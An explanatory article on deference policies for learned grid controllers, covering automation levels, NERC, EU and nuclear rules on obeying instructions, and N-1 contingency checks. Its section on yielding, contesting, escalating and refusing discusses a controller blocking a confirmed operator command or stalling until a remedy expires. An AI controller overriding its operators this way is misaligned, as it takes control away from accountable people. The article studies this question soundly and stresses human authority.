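# How learned controllers should defer to human operators in critical infrastructure control rooms

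## What does an AI controller do in a control room, and what does deferring mean?

In a control room, a few people on shift run a large technical system, such as a power grid, a railway or a chemical plant. The operator is the person with the authority to run it in real time. Operators have long worked with automatic equipment that follows rules written by engineers. More recently, grid companies and universities have been building learned controllers, which are control programs whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or in simulation. Such a program will eventually assess a situation differently from the operator who is giving it a command. Its deference policy is the rule for what it does then, such as carrying out the command anyway, asking the operator to reconsider, calling in someone else, or declining.

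Power grids are a good place to study that rule because their regulations on obedience are in writing and researchers train controllers in simulators that anyone can download.

### Inside a grid control room

High-voltage lines carry electricity from power stations towards towns and factories, and they meet at substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that the operator must respect at all times: every line stays within its thermal limit, voltage stays within a safe range, and generation matches consumption. A line that carries too much power heats up, sags towards the ground and can suffer permanent damage. Disconnecting the line protects it, but its power shifts to the remaining lines in proportions set by physics rather than by the operators. One of those lines may then overload too, and a blackout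 can spread this way.

Operators follow all this on dozens of screens. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE (2020), describes alarms, live measurements, forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, and a simulator for testing a remedy before applying it. The search for a remedy is mostly manual. An operator thinks of one based on experience, simulates it, and carries it out if the results look right.

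The cheapest remedies change the grid's topology, the pattern of its connections. An operator can remotely switch a line in or out, or reconfigure a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Separating two busbars turns one junction into two and sends the power along other routes. Redispatch, which moves generation from one place to another, is expensive. Koster (2025) notes in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written at the Dutch grid company TenneT, that producers need compensation for lost output and that arranging it takes lengthy communication with outside parties. Batteries help in some places. Shedding load, which means cutting customers off, is a last resort.

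Koster's list also includes breaking the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single contingency on a defined set. A contingency is the sudden loss of one element, such as a line or a generator. Operators normally keep to this rule, but in a critical situation they may knowingly give up that margin for a while to clear an overload. A machine that checks commands therefore can't tell from the command alone whether a violation is a slip or a considered choice.

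Problems on a grid develop at very different speeds. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025), a presentation on RTE's new automatic controller, divides the work into layers. Protection systems, which are relays and other simple devices that act on fixed limits without human approval, work in milliseconds. Automatic control of a small area works in seconds. Optimisation takes minutes to days and is the only layer in which a person has time to take part. Deadlines vary even within that layer, since switching a line is quick and starting a power station can take hours.

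Marot and colleagues give an example of how this affects a decision. At 7:00 an operator sees two problems in the forecast, either of which may turn out to be wrong. An incident at about 9:00 could overload lines in one area, but three remedies would still be available after it happened. Another incident could hit a neighbouring area at about 8:30. The only remedy there is preventive, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. By 8:00 a new simulation shows that the 9:00 problem has disappeared, so waiting was the best choice in the first area, but in the neighbouring area it would have meant losing the only remedy.

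### Reinforcement learning, and why grid companies study it

Many experimental grid controllers come out of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of a simulated grid, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over a great many rounds, training adjusts the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state, so as to raise the total reward it can expect. In a single run through the simulator that total is

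$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where each *r* is the reward at one step, numbered from 0 to *T*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest *G* on average.

In 2019 RTE started a series of public contests in this, called Learning to Run a Power Network. It also released Grid2Op, a simulator that moves a realistic grid forward in five-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that topology changes cost almost nothing but go largely unused because there are far too many of them to search. The grid for the 2022 contest had 118 substations and 186 lines, and *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the upper bound on its possible configurations at 2^532, a number with 161 digits. Conventional optimisation copes badly with a search that large,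 especially because each choice affects the choices open later in the day. A trained agent has done much of its computing in advance, and the one in the 2022 paper produced recommendations in less than a second.

Learned methods are fast, but NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by the British system operator from about October 2025, describes them as fragile when the network changes, less accurate on data unlike their training data, and hard to interpret.

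There is also a gap that matters more for deference. In the basic set-up nobody gives the agent orders. The state describes the grid, the actions change it and the reward scores the outcome, and the operator appears nowhere. An agent trained like this has no deference policy, good or bad, until someone adds one. (The 2021 contest took a step in that direction by having agents raise an alarm when they needed a person's attention.)

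### Who has to act for something to happen

How much a disagreement matters depends on how much the machine does by itself. A relay is fixed automation that trips the line at a preset limit, without assessing the situation. An adviser recommends actions for a person to carry out. A controller with a veto window announces each action and then takes it unless the operator stops it in time. An autonomous controller acts without waiting for anyone, and may or may not report afterwards.

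In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, then at MIT, drew up a finer scale that engineers still cite. Its usual form has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a narrowed selection at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and levels 7 to 9 differ in how much it tells the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

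*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses three coarser modes. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the AI provides information and recommendations, and the operator carries out every action. Under joint decision-making, the operator and the AI can both observe, decide and act, so each has to track what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of autonomous functions. When something fails, the operator steps in, and the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation.

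Scales of this kind grade how much the machine does on its own initiative. They do not cover well the cases where the operator initiates an action that conflicts with the controller's assessment. A controller that only advises can display the conflict, but it cannot stop the operator from switching the line. Deference becomes a serious design question once the operator's commands pass through the controller, or once the controller is already acting on the same equipment.

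### What is in use at the end of 2026

Much of the AI that grid companies use in late 2026 supports planning and maintenance rather than grid operation. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026). PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, has an AI tool that reviews connection requests. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, sees a major role for better tools but says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports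 that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools for grid operations and real-time operator support. These would bring AI closer to the control room, but the funding does not show that they work yet.

The best-documented case of advice inside the control room is GridOptions at TenneT, described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024). It covers nine substations in a crowded part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Each evening, it uses forecasts for the next day to evaluate several strategies, each a schedule that fixes the grid's topology for every time step of that day. For each strategy, it calculates the load on the lines, both with everything in service and after the loss of single elements. The operator compares the strategies on a dashboard and picks one or none.

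The original plan was to search all the relevant topologies afresh for each day and offer the best 20 to 30 strategies. That took too long to compute and could have overloaded the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The first deployed version therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the team revises less often, for example once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators. Even so, fairly simple strategies often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

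GridOptions is an advisory tool, not a learned controller. Its first version uses optimisation, with machine learning only a possible way to speed it up, though people in the field call it an AI tool. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, several of whom work for grid companies, count it among the first AI-based tools to reach a control room and describe the whole practice as "still in its infancy". They would try more advanced modes only after the present version has proved reliable.

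NESO found much the same elsewhere. It interviewed six vendors and nine grid companies, with contributions from experts at the research institute EPRI, and counted 13 companies with topology tools at least partly in operation. Usually a support team runs the simulations and passes advice to the operators. A few companies are in the early stages of using machine learning. Most of the tools are separate from the systems operators use to monitor and switch the grid, and NESO describes current solutions as "confined to test environments or limited control room support". Still, one tool in North America saved $100 million in congestion costs.

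RTE's NAZA, the subject of Parisot's presentation, is a closed-loop controller for areas of about ten substations. It measures, calculates and acts without a person in between, following set-points from the layer above. It uses model predictive control, which works out the best next moves from an explicit model of the network, applies the first and then calculates again. Engineers wrote that model, and the controller did not learn its behaviour by trial and error. None of these accounts describes a learned controller that switches live transmission equipment without a person's approval.

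The European project AI4REALNET is working towards that possibility, among others. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million and covers electricity, rail and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of progress to September 2025, the project aims to develop methods for the whole range from full human control to trustworthy full AI control, and to test them in open simulators. The test protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

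Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presents the project's open-source software, including a module that tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. The partners planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The LF Energy foundation hosts the software and lists it at the "Sandbox" stage. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a move from simulation to real operation in which the assistant alerts the operator when its data are too poor for full autonomy. This is a rule for handing work back to a person, and it doesn't cover how the assistant should respond when that person gives an order it calculates to be dangerous.

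### Yield, contest, escalate, refuse

If an operator's commands pass through a learned controller, the controller can respond in four ways to a command that differs from its own assessment.

Yielding means carrying out the operator's command, with or without a warning. Suppose an operator orders a substation split that will leave a line at 85 per cent of its limit, and the controller has found one that would leave it at 80 per cent. Both are safe. A controller that yields makes the split the operator ordered and perhaps shows the alternative.

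A controller contests a command by holding it briefly, stating the objection and asking the operator to confirm or change it. For example, suppose an operator orders a line out of service for maintenance, and the controller calculates that if a parallel line then failed, a third would overload. The controller shows the operator this result and waits for a response. The operator may have picked the wrong line, or may be giving up the N-1 margin on purpose.

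When the operator can't settle a disagreement, the controller can escalate it, which means bringing it to someone with more authority or information. For example, if a switching order would push power onto a neighbouring company's line, the staff in that company's control room know whether the line can take it. The controller can raise the question with the shift supervisor, who can call them.

A controller refuses when it does not carry out a command even after the operator has confirmed it. For example, suppose an operator loses track of a repair crew working on a line, orders the line back into service, and then confirms the order. A controller that refuses keeps the line switched off. Refusing in this sense leaves the grid as it was and does not permit the controller to take some other action of its own.

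All of these except yielding take time, and grid conditions keep changing in the meantime. In the example from Marot and colleagues, the operator had a couple of minutes to use the only preventive remedy. A controller that spent those minutes contesting the order would in effect have overruled the operator by letting the time run out.

### What "the human decides" leaves open

Designers commonly deal with all this by leaving the final decision to a person. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2023) turned an agent trained for fully autonomous control into an adviser. It returns a set of options in less than three seconds, and the operator must confirm one before anything is carried out. They chose this design to preserve human control and accountability. It is sensible for an adviser, but incomplete as a deference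 policy.

Saying that a controller defers to a human does not specify which human. Marot and colleagues point out that several operators act on the same interconnected grid at once and do not always coordinate easily. Where a support team runs the tool, which NESO found to be the usual arrangement, the person who best understands its advice may not be the person operating the grid.

Viebahn and colleagues leave the choice of strategy to the operator partly because the operator may have information that did not exist when the computation ran, which is a good reason to defer. But the controller may have simulated hundreds of contingencies that the operator has had no time to look at. If the controller's objection never reaches the operator in a usable form, the operator makes the decision in name only but is still responsible for it. Koster borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position,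 in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure without having had meaningful control over it.

An agent that answers in three seconds saves little time if the operator needs ten minutes to understand the answer. TenneT's retreat to a fixed shortlist suggests that understanding an answer often takes longer than producing it. That delay, more than any wish to be rid of operators, will create pressure to let the agent act first.

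The hardest case is when the operator doesn't answer. Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale both give a human the final decision, and they differ only in what the machine does without a response. At level 5 it does nothing, and at level 6 it goes ahead. A controller that has objected to a command needs the same kind of default. Suppose it has displayed its objection while the operator is on the telephone arranging a redispatch. After a minute, the controller could execute the command, drop it, or keep holding it. Executing it does the damage the objection was meant to prevent if the command was a slip, but dropping it may lose the line if the command was the only remedy for an overload.

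## Who must obey whom in a control room, and do the rules cover AI?

Grid companies had to settle who obeys whom long before anyone proposed a learned controller, because a large grid has many owners and an order to switch a line or raise a generator's output often goes from one company's staff to another's. In the United States and much of Canada, the rules for such orders come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a company that breaks one can face a penalty of more than $1 million per violation per day.

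### The duty to comply

An Operating Instruction is a real-time command to change or preserve the state of a grid element. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6), a company that receives one must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it can't comply, it must tell the company that gave the instruction.

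Instructions pass down a chain of organisations. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area covering several companies' grids. Within that area, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines and balancing authorities keep generation matched to consumption. Generator operators, which run power stations, and distribution providers, which run local networks, mostly receive instructions. All of these names refer to organisations, and the people on shift act for them. TOP-001-6 covers instructions from transmission operators and balancing authorities. A companion standard, IRO-001, gives the reliability coordinator's instructions the same force, with the same exceptions.

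A balancing authority and a transmission operator must comply with each other's instructions, so the chain isn't a strict ranking. If they want opposite things from the same power station, the reliability coordinator can instruct them both.

Suppose a transmission operator tells a power station to raise its output by 100 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line. The station is excused if a failed pump makes the increase physically impossible. The equipment exception applies if the increase would push a turbine past its rated temperature, the safety exception if it would put a maintenance worker in danger, and the regulatory exception if it would make the station discharge hotter water than its permit allows. If the station's staff merely think another station would do the job better, no exception applies and they must raise the output.

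NERC also requires a company to be able to show that it complied with each instruction, using dated logs, voice recordings, electronic messages or equivalent evidence. If it didn't comply, it must supply a copy of the requirement that compliance would have violated and a record that it told the issuer.

So a company that refuses a command on one of these grounds needs a text to cite, usually one written before the dispute began. If a learned controller refuses because it calculates a higher expected reward from doing something else, that calculation is of little use to an auditor. A calculation showing that the command would load a transformer beyond its rating is far better evidence, because the rating is written down and another engineer can repeat the calculation.

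When two parties work from different operating limits, the standard requires the transmission operator to keep to the most restrictive one. This rule doesn't help with an order that is within every limit but still looks like a mistake.

These duties bind companies, so it matters where the controller is installed. If the power station in the example has a learned controller that receives the transmission operator's instructions electronically, and the controller rejects one, the station has refused it and must produce the evidence. If the controller is instead in the transmission operator's own control room, between the human operator's screen and the company's breakers, no other company is involved when the human operator orders a line out of service. TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to keep its area reliable by its own actions as well as by instructing others, so a controller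 that blocked the command would interfere with the company's own duty. The standard lists no permitted exceptions for that case, because NERC had no reason to expect a company's equipment to block commands from its own staff.

Some existing duties would plausibly apply to a controller in that position anyway. People on shift must have authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of monitoring and assessment tools. The company must also notify its reliability coordinator when such equipment has an unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more. If a learned controller counts as control equipment, engineers couldn't take it offline for retraining without the shift's approval.

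### Repeating an instruction back

A second standard, NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4, approved by FERC in 2015), covers how people pass on instructions. It sets out what the industry calls three-part communication, in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct.

Suppose a transmission operator's control room tells a distribution company to open breaker 214 at a substation. The person receiving the call repeats the instruction, not necessarily word for word. If the reply mentions breaker 241, the caller gives the instruction again. If there is no reply, or the other person hasn't understood, the caller must take an alternative action, which the standard doesn't specify.

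The person receiving the call can either repeat the instruction or ask the caller to issue it again, and the standard doesn't require a reason for asking. This is the most natural point to raise a doubt. Someone who thinks that breaker 214 feeds a hospital can mention the hospital when asking for the instruction again, and the caller then has to check the order again before anything happens.

The read-back COM-002-4 requires is meant to catch miscommunication. If the caller means breaker 215 but says 214, the recipient can repeat "214" correctly, the caller can confirm it out of habit, and the wrong breaker opens even though both followed the rule. Hearing the number repeated only gives the caller a chance to notice the mistake. COM-002-4 has no step in which the recipient says whether the order is wise. A recipient who wants to challenge the order has to rely on the exceptions in TOP-001-6.

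NERC still requires companies to train people before they give or receive such instructions, and the companies that issue most of them must check every year that staff follow the protocol. Skipping the protocol during an emergency is itself a violation, which NERC grades as severe if instability or cascading failures follow.

These requirements apply only to spoken instructions between two people, so COM-002-4 doesn't require a controller to repeat a command that an operator clicks or types. Control-room software often includes a similar check anyway. In a common arrangement called select-before-operate, the operator selects a breaker, the system shows which one is selected, and the operator then sends a separate command to open it. A learned controller could also show the predicted consequence, for instance that opening breaker 214 will cut off 12,000 customers. An operator who meant to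 open 215 would be much more likely to notice that than a wrong digit.

### Europe, and the nuclear exception

The European Union's 2017 system operation guideline, a binding regulation, imposes a similar duty. When a transmission company activates a remedial action, such as redispatch, the distribution companies and large users connected to its grid must carry out the instructions that affect them. Before activating one in the normal state or the alert state (in which a contingency could push the grid past its limits), the transmission company must assess the effects together with the parties concerned. In worse conditions, it need only coordinate with them as far as possible.

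The arrangement between national transmission companies is closer to the American one. Under the EU's 2019 Electricity Regulation, regional coordination centres can issue coordinated actions to these companies, which must carry them out unless doing so would violate their operational security limits. A company that declines must promptly report detailed reasons to the centre and the other transmission companies in the region.

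American nuclear regulation also covers emergencies in which following the written limits would itself be dangerous. A reactor's licence and technical specifications restrict how its staff may run it. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, proposed letting a plant depart from them in an emergency, and that proposal became section 50.54(x) of its regulations. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious action within the rules that would protect the public equally well. Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure, and the NRC has explained that this is the lowest rank that may do so. The plant must then notify the NRC within an hour. The newer Part 53 of the regulations, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition, has nearly the same rule but also lets a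 "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval.

Command-checking software that held operators rigidly to the technical specifications would block an action the law allows, just when it was most needed. A similar problem arises when grid operators knowingly give up the N-1 margin for a while. Nuclear rules reserve the power to depart from them for a particular rank and require a report afterwards. Software can apply that arrangement only if it can tell a senior operator's command from a trainee's, so identifying both simply as "the operator" is not enough.

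### What applies to AI

These rules assume that people, or companies acting through people, give and receive the orders. In a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC recommended that the operator have the final input on any action an AI system generates. The white paper is guidance, so ignoring it would not in itself break a standard. NERC's cybersecurity standards are mandatory, but according to a blog post on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Utilities still have to meet them for whatever systems they run.

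NERC's work on AI in 2026 has mainly concerned data centres as customers of the grid. In July FERC ordered it to write mandatory standards for data centres and similar "computational loads". *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that these loads can affect the grid because they are large and sensitive to changes in voltage and frequency. Less than a week after the order, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid of the utility Dominion after an ordinary fault. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes the incident and NERC's draft standards. Under the drafts, owners of large data centres would have to comply with Operating Instructions, and the companies operating the centres would have to train staff to receive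 spoken ones. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). A company that trains AI models may therefore soon have a legal duty to obey grid operators, but NERC does not appear to be preparing a comparable standard for AI models that help to run the grid.

Nuclear regulation is stricter about who may operate the controls. Section 50.54(i) of the NRC's regulations lets only licensed operators manipulate them, with narrow exceptions, and section 55.3 (eCFR) requires a person to hold an NRC licence before doing an operator's job. These provisions can't be a ban on automation, because reactors have automatic systems that shut them down without operator action. It is less clear how the provisions would apply to a learned controller.

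The NRC published a review in October 2024 of whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides cover AI. In November 2026 it still reported that the framework was "generally sufficient", with some areas that might need clarification. NRC slides on the review list eight categories of potential gap, including the habitability of plants under autonomous operation and "implied manual actions", which presumably means requirements that assume a human will act. *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, criticizes the agency for having no regulations designed for AI. This is compatible with the NRC's finding, since the dispute is over whether general rules are enough. For a controller that might question an operator's order, implied manual actions look like the first gap to close.

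The most detailed official advice is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that monitor and run physical equipment), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. They warn that when AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise companies to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should negotiate with vendors over when AI features can be turned off, and keep control of this themselves. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety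 decisions".

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs record AI decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. This would help with NERC's evidence rules. Without it, a company asked why it didn't carry out an Operating Instruction might be unable to show whether a person decided against it or a program stopped it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has binding law on human oversight of AI, but it won't apply to grid controllers before the end of 2027. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor its operation, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the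 system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Whether a grid controller is high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose. Annex III lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The Act's preamble describes these components as directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller meant to clear overloads before they damage a line would probably qualify, but a tool that forecasts demand for purchasing probably would not. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify because it relieves congested lines, but a person chooses every strategy a day ahead. The Act also exempts listed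 systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but a developer relying on that exemption must document the reasoning.

The duties for Annex III systems, which include grid controllers that count as safety components, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment, to 2 August 2028. This later date could apply to a learned controller sold as a safety component of a chemical plant's pressure vessels. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Grid companies retrain controllers as their networks change, so there will be arguments about which changes are significant.

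Three of the four responses to a command fit Article 14 fairly clearly. A controller that yields, briefly contests the command or escalates it leaves the operator in charge, provided any delay doesn't determine the outcome. Refusal is harder to reconcile with the article. Blocking a confirmed command seems compatible with a right to override only if the operator can carry it out another way, such as by switching the controller off or sending the command by a route that bypasses it. The refusal would then be a very strong obstacle, but a person would still have the final say.

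NERC's white paper, the security agencies' guidance and Article 14 mainly cover a person checking the AI's output. They offer much less on what should happen when the AI has evidence that the person's order may be wrong. TOP-001-6 covers that situation for people, so one could treat the controller as another recipient of instructions, with the same duties and exceptions.

### Is a controller like a human recipient?

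Not every human who receives instructions holds a licence. Reactor operators do, but on the North American grid NERC requires certification only for the people who run the system for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. Staff at a power station or distribution company can receive Operating Instructions without that certificate, as long as they have had the required training. The grid therefore already trusts uncertified recipients with the exceptions in TOP-001-6. Their employers have trained them, and they work with colleagues who know the plant. A company would need some equivalent basis for trusting a controller, and testing is the obvious candidate.

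People can also explain why they resist an instruction. A transmission operator who asks can learn in ten seconds that a crew is working on the line. A learned controller may have no data about the crew, because that information is on a whiteboard or in a phone call, and any explanation it produces may not reflect how it reached its output. After the event, though, engineers can test a controller's refusal in a way they can't test a person's. If the company has kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, they can rerun the situation, change one measurement and see whether the refusal goes away.

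The comparison is weakest on liability. NERC penalizes companies, so even a human recipient is rarely penalized directly for wrongly refusing an order, but people can lose their jobs or certificates, and the NRC can revoke a reactor operator's licence. Those risks give them a reason to refuse only when they're fairly sure, and not to carry out an order that will obviously hurt someone. A learned controller has no job or licence to lose, so its designers have to set its threshold for refusing, and the consequences fall on others.

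Who else can be held responsible depends on the country. In the United States, the utility remains answerable to its regulators, but its terms of service often limit what customers can claim when they lose power. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive will make developers easier to sue. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective controller could seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. A factory that lost a day's production couldn't use the directive and would have to rely on contracts and national law.

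None of this gives a utility much reason to let its controller refuse an order. If the controller logs a warning and yields, the records will show that a named operator confirmed the order. If it wrongly refuses, they will show that the company's own software blocked a valid command. A cautious legal department would choose the warning, even where refusal would be safer.

Rules for individual recipients also don't address many recipients making the same mistake together. When staff at one power station misread an instruction and refuse it, the transmission operator can call another station. If twenty stations run the same controller, a flaw in its training could make all twenty refuse the same kind of instruction on the same afternoon. Each refusal would appear permitted under TOP-001-6 from that station's records alone.

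## How can an N-1 check show that a command is dangerous?

On a power grid, a controller's best grounds for objecting to an order usually come from the N-1 check, which control rooms already run all day to calculate what would happen if the grid lost one more element.

### The rule and its limits

In the N-1 rule, N stands for all the elements in service and 1 for the one that is lost. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) explains that power flows, voltage and frequency must be within limits both before and after any such loss.

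The check covers the losses on a contingency list, which normally includes individual lines, transformers and generators. A reliability coordinator can add events that take out several elements at once. After a single loss, flows and voltages must be within emergency limits. After one of the added events, the grid only has to avoid instability, cascading failure and uncontrolled separation into islands.

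The limits are called system operating limits. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* describes three kinds: equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. Equipment ratings depend on how long the equipment carries the load. A line can carry its normal rating through the daily cycle of demand without ageing early, and a higher emergency rating for a fixed period, such as four hours or 15 minutes.

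NERC gives the example of a line with a normal rating of 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of loading that is close to megawatts on most lines), a four-hour rating of 900 and a 15-minute rating of 950. The line now carries 500. If the simulated loss of another element would push it to 975, the operator must act in advance, because 975 exceeds even the 15-minute rating. If the result is 925, the operator may wait, as long as there is a plan that could bring the flow down within 15 minutes of the loss. If the plan is too slow, the operator must get the calculated flow below 900 beforehand. A useful check therefore reports whether there is a violation, how far the flow would exceed the limit and how long the equipment could withstand it.

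An interconnection reliability operating limit is one whose violation could lead to instability, separation or cascading failures over a wide area. Each has a maximum violation time (T_v), which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. Under NERC's standard TOP-001-6, a transmission operator must not exceed such a limit for longer than its T_v. The company must also make sure the grid is assessed at least once every 30 minutes, and must start its operating plan when an assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded.

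When limits differ, the rule is to use the most limiting value. If one company's database rates a shared line at 500 MW and the neighbour's rates it at 450 MW, a controller given only the first figure will approve commands that the rule forbids. The criteria also change. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists a successor to FAC-011-4, the standard they come from, among the projects out for ballot in summer 2026.

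### From measurements to a list of violations

Contingency analysis starts with the flows, voltages and switch positions that meters and breakers across the grid report to the control room every few seconds. These readings are noisy and incomplete, and some contradict each other. If 300 MW appears to enter a substation with no customers and only 280 MW appears to leave, at least one meter is wrong.

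The next step, state estimation, finds the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the readings. This produces a complete and consistent model of the grid's current state, including places that have no meter.

The software then removes one element from this model, solves the power flow equations for what remains, puts the element back and removes the next. The usual solver, Newton-Raphson, guesses the voltages, calculates how far the power at each busbar is from balancing, corrects the guess and repeats. The software then compares every flow and voltage with its limit. Operators typically see the results as a ranked list of violations rather than as probabilities, according to *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026).

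*Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment that looks 24 hours ahead and restarts every 15 minutes, which takes millions of simulations a day on a real grid. When one of the simulated losses really happens, the old results no longer apply and the analysis has to begin again from the new state.

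To check a command, a controller adds one step to the usual N-1 check by applying the command to the grid model before simulating any losses.

### A formula for losing a line

For lines there is a shortcut that avoids solving the full equations. The flow on line *l* after the loss of line *k* is approximately

$$f_l' = f_l + \mathrm{LODF}_{l,k} \times f_k$$

where $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the loss. LODF stands for line outage distribution factor. It is the share of line *k*'s flow that moves onto line *l*. If the factor is 0.5 and line *k* was carrying 300 MW, line *l* gains 150 MW.

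The factor can also be negative, which means that losing line *k* reduces the load on line *l*, so opening a line can sometimes relieve an overload. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) uses these factors to guide an agent's exploration towards line removals that reduce the load on the busiest line. On a simulated 36-bus grid, this agent avoided a blackout for an average of 6,657 of 8,062 time steps, compared with 5,929 for an agent that explored at random.

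The factor follows from how the network shares out power. Suppose someone feeds 1 MW in at one end of line *k* and takes it out at the other end. Some of it flows along line *k* itself, a share written $h_{kk}$, and some takes other routes, including a share $h_{lk}$ over line *l*. Then

$$\mathrm{LODF}_{l,k} = \frac{h_{lk}}{1 - h_{kk}}$$

We can simulate the loss of line *k* while leaving it in the model. We add *t* megawatts at one end of the line and remove them at the other, choosing *t* so that line *k* carries exactly *t*. All the added power then flows along line *k*, and the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were gone. The flow on line *k* is $f_k + h_{kk}t$. Setting this equal to *t* gives $t = f_k/(1 - h_{kk})$, and line *l* gains $h_{lk}t$.

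If line *k* is the only link between two parts of the grid, the share $h_{kk}$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The formula should fail here, because losing the line would split the grid and leave no other route for its power. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) proves that the share is below 1 for every other line.

### An order that breaks no limit

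Suppose three identical lines, each rated 500 MW, join two substations and together carry 900 MW, or 300 MW each. Power fed in at one end splits equally, so each line's share is one third. If one line is lost, the fraction of its flow that moves to each remaining line is (1/3)/(2/3), or 0.5. Each remaining line would then carry 300 + 0.5 × 300 = 450 MW, which is below its rating, so the grid is N-1 secure.

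An operator now orders one of the lines opened for maintenance. The other two then carry 450 MW each, which is 90 per cent of their rating, so no limit is broken and no alarm sounds. Each carries half the flow, so the factor is 1, and losing one would put 450 + 1 × 450 = 900 MW on the other. A relay would soon trip that line too, leaving no path for the 900 MW.

The routine assessment does not reveal this beforehand, because it starts from the present grid with all three lines in service and correctly finds that losing any one is harmless. The next assessment after the switching would show the problem, but under a 30-minute rule it could come half an hour later. A controller has to simulate the command and the next loss together before anyone opens the line. An operator set off the European disturbance of November 2006 by ordering a line opened without a full calculation of this kind.

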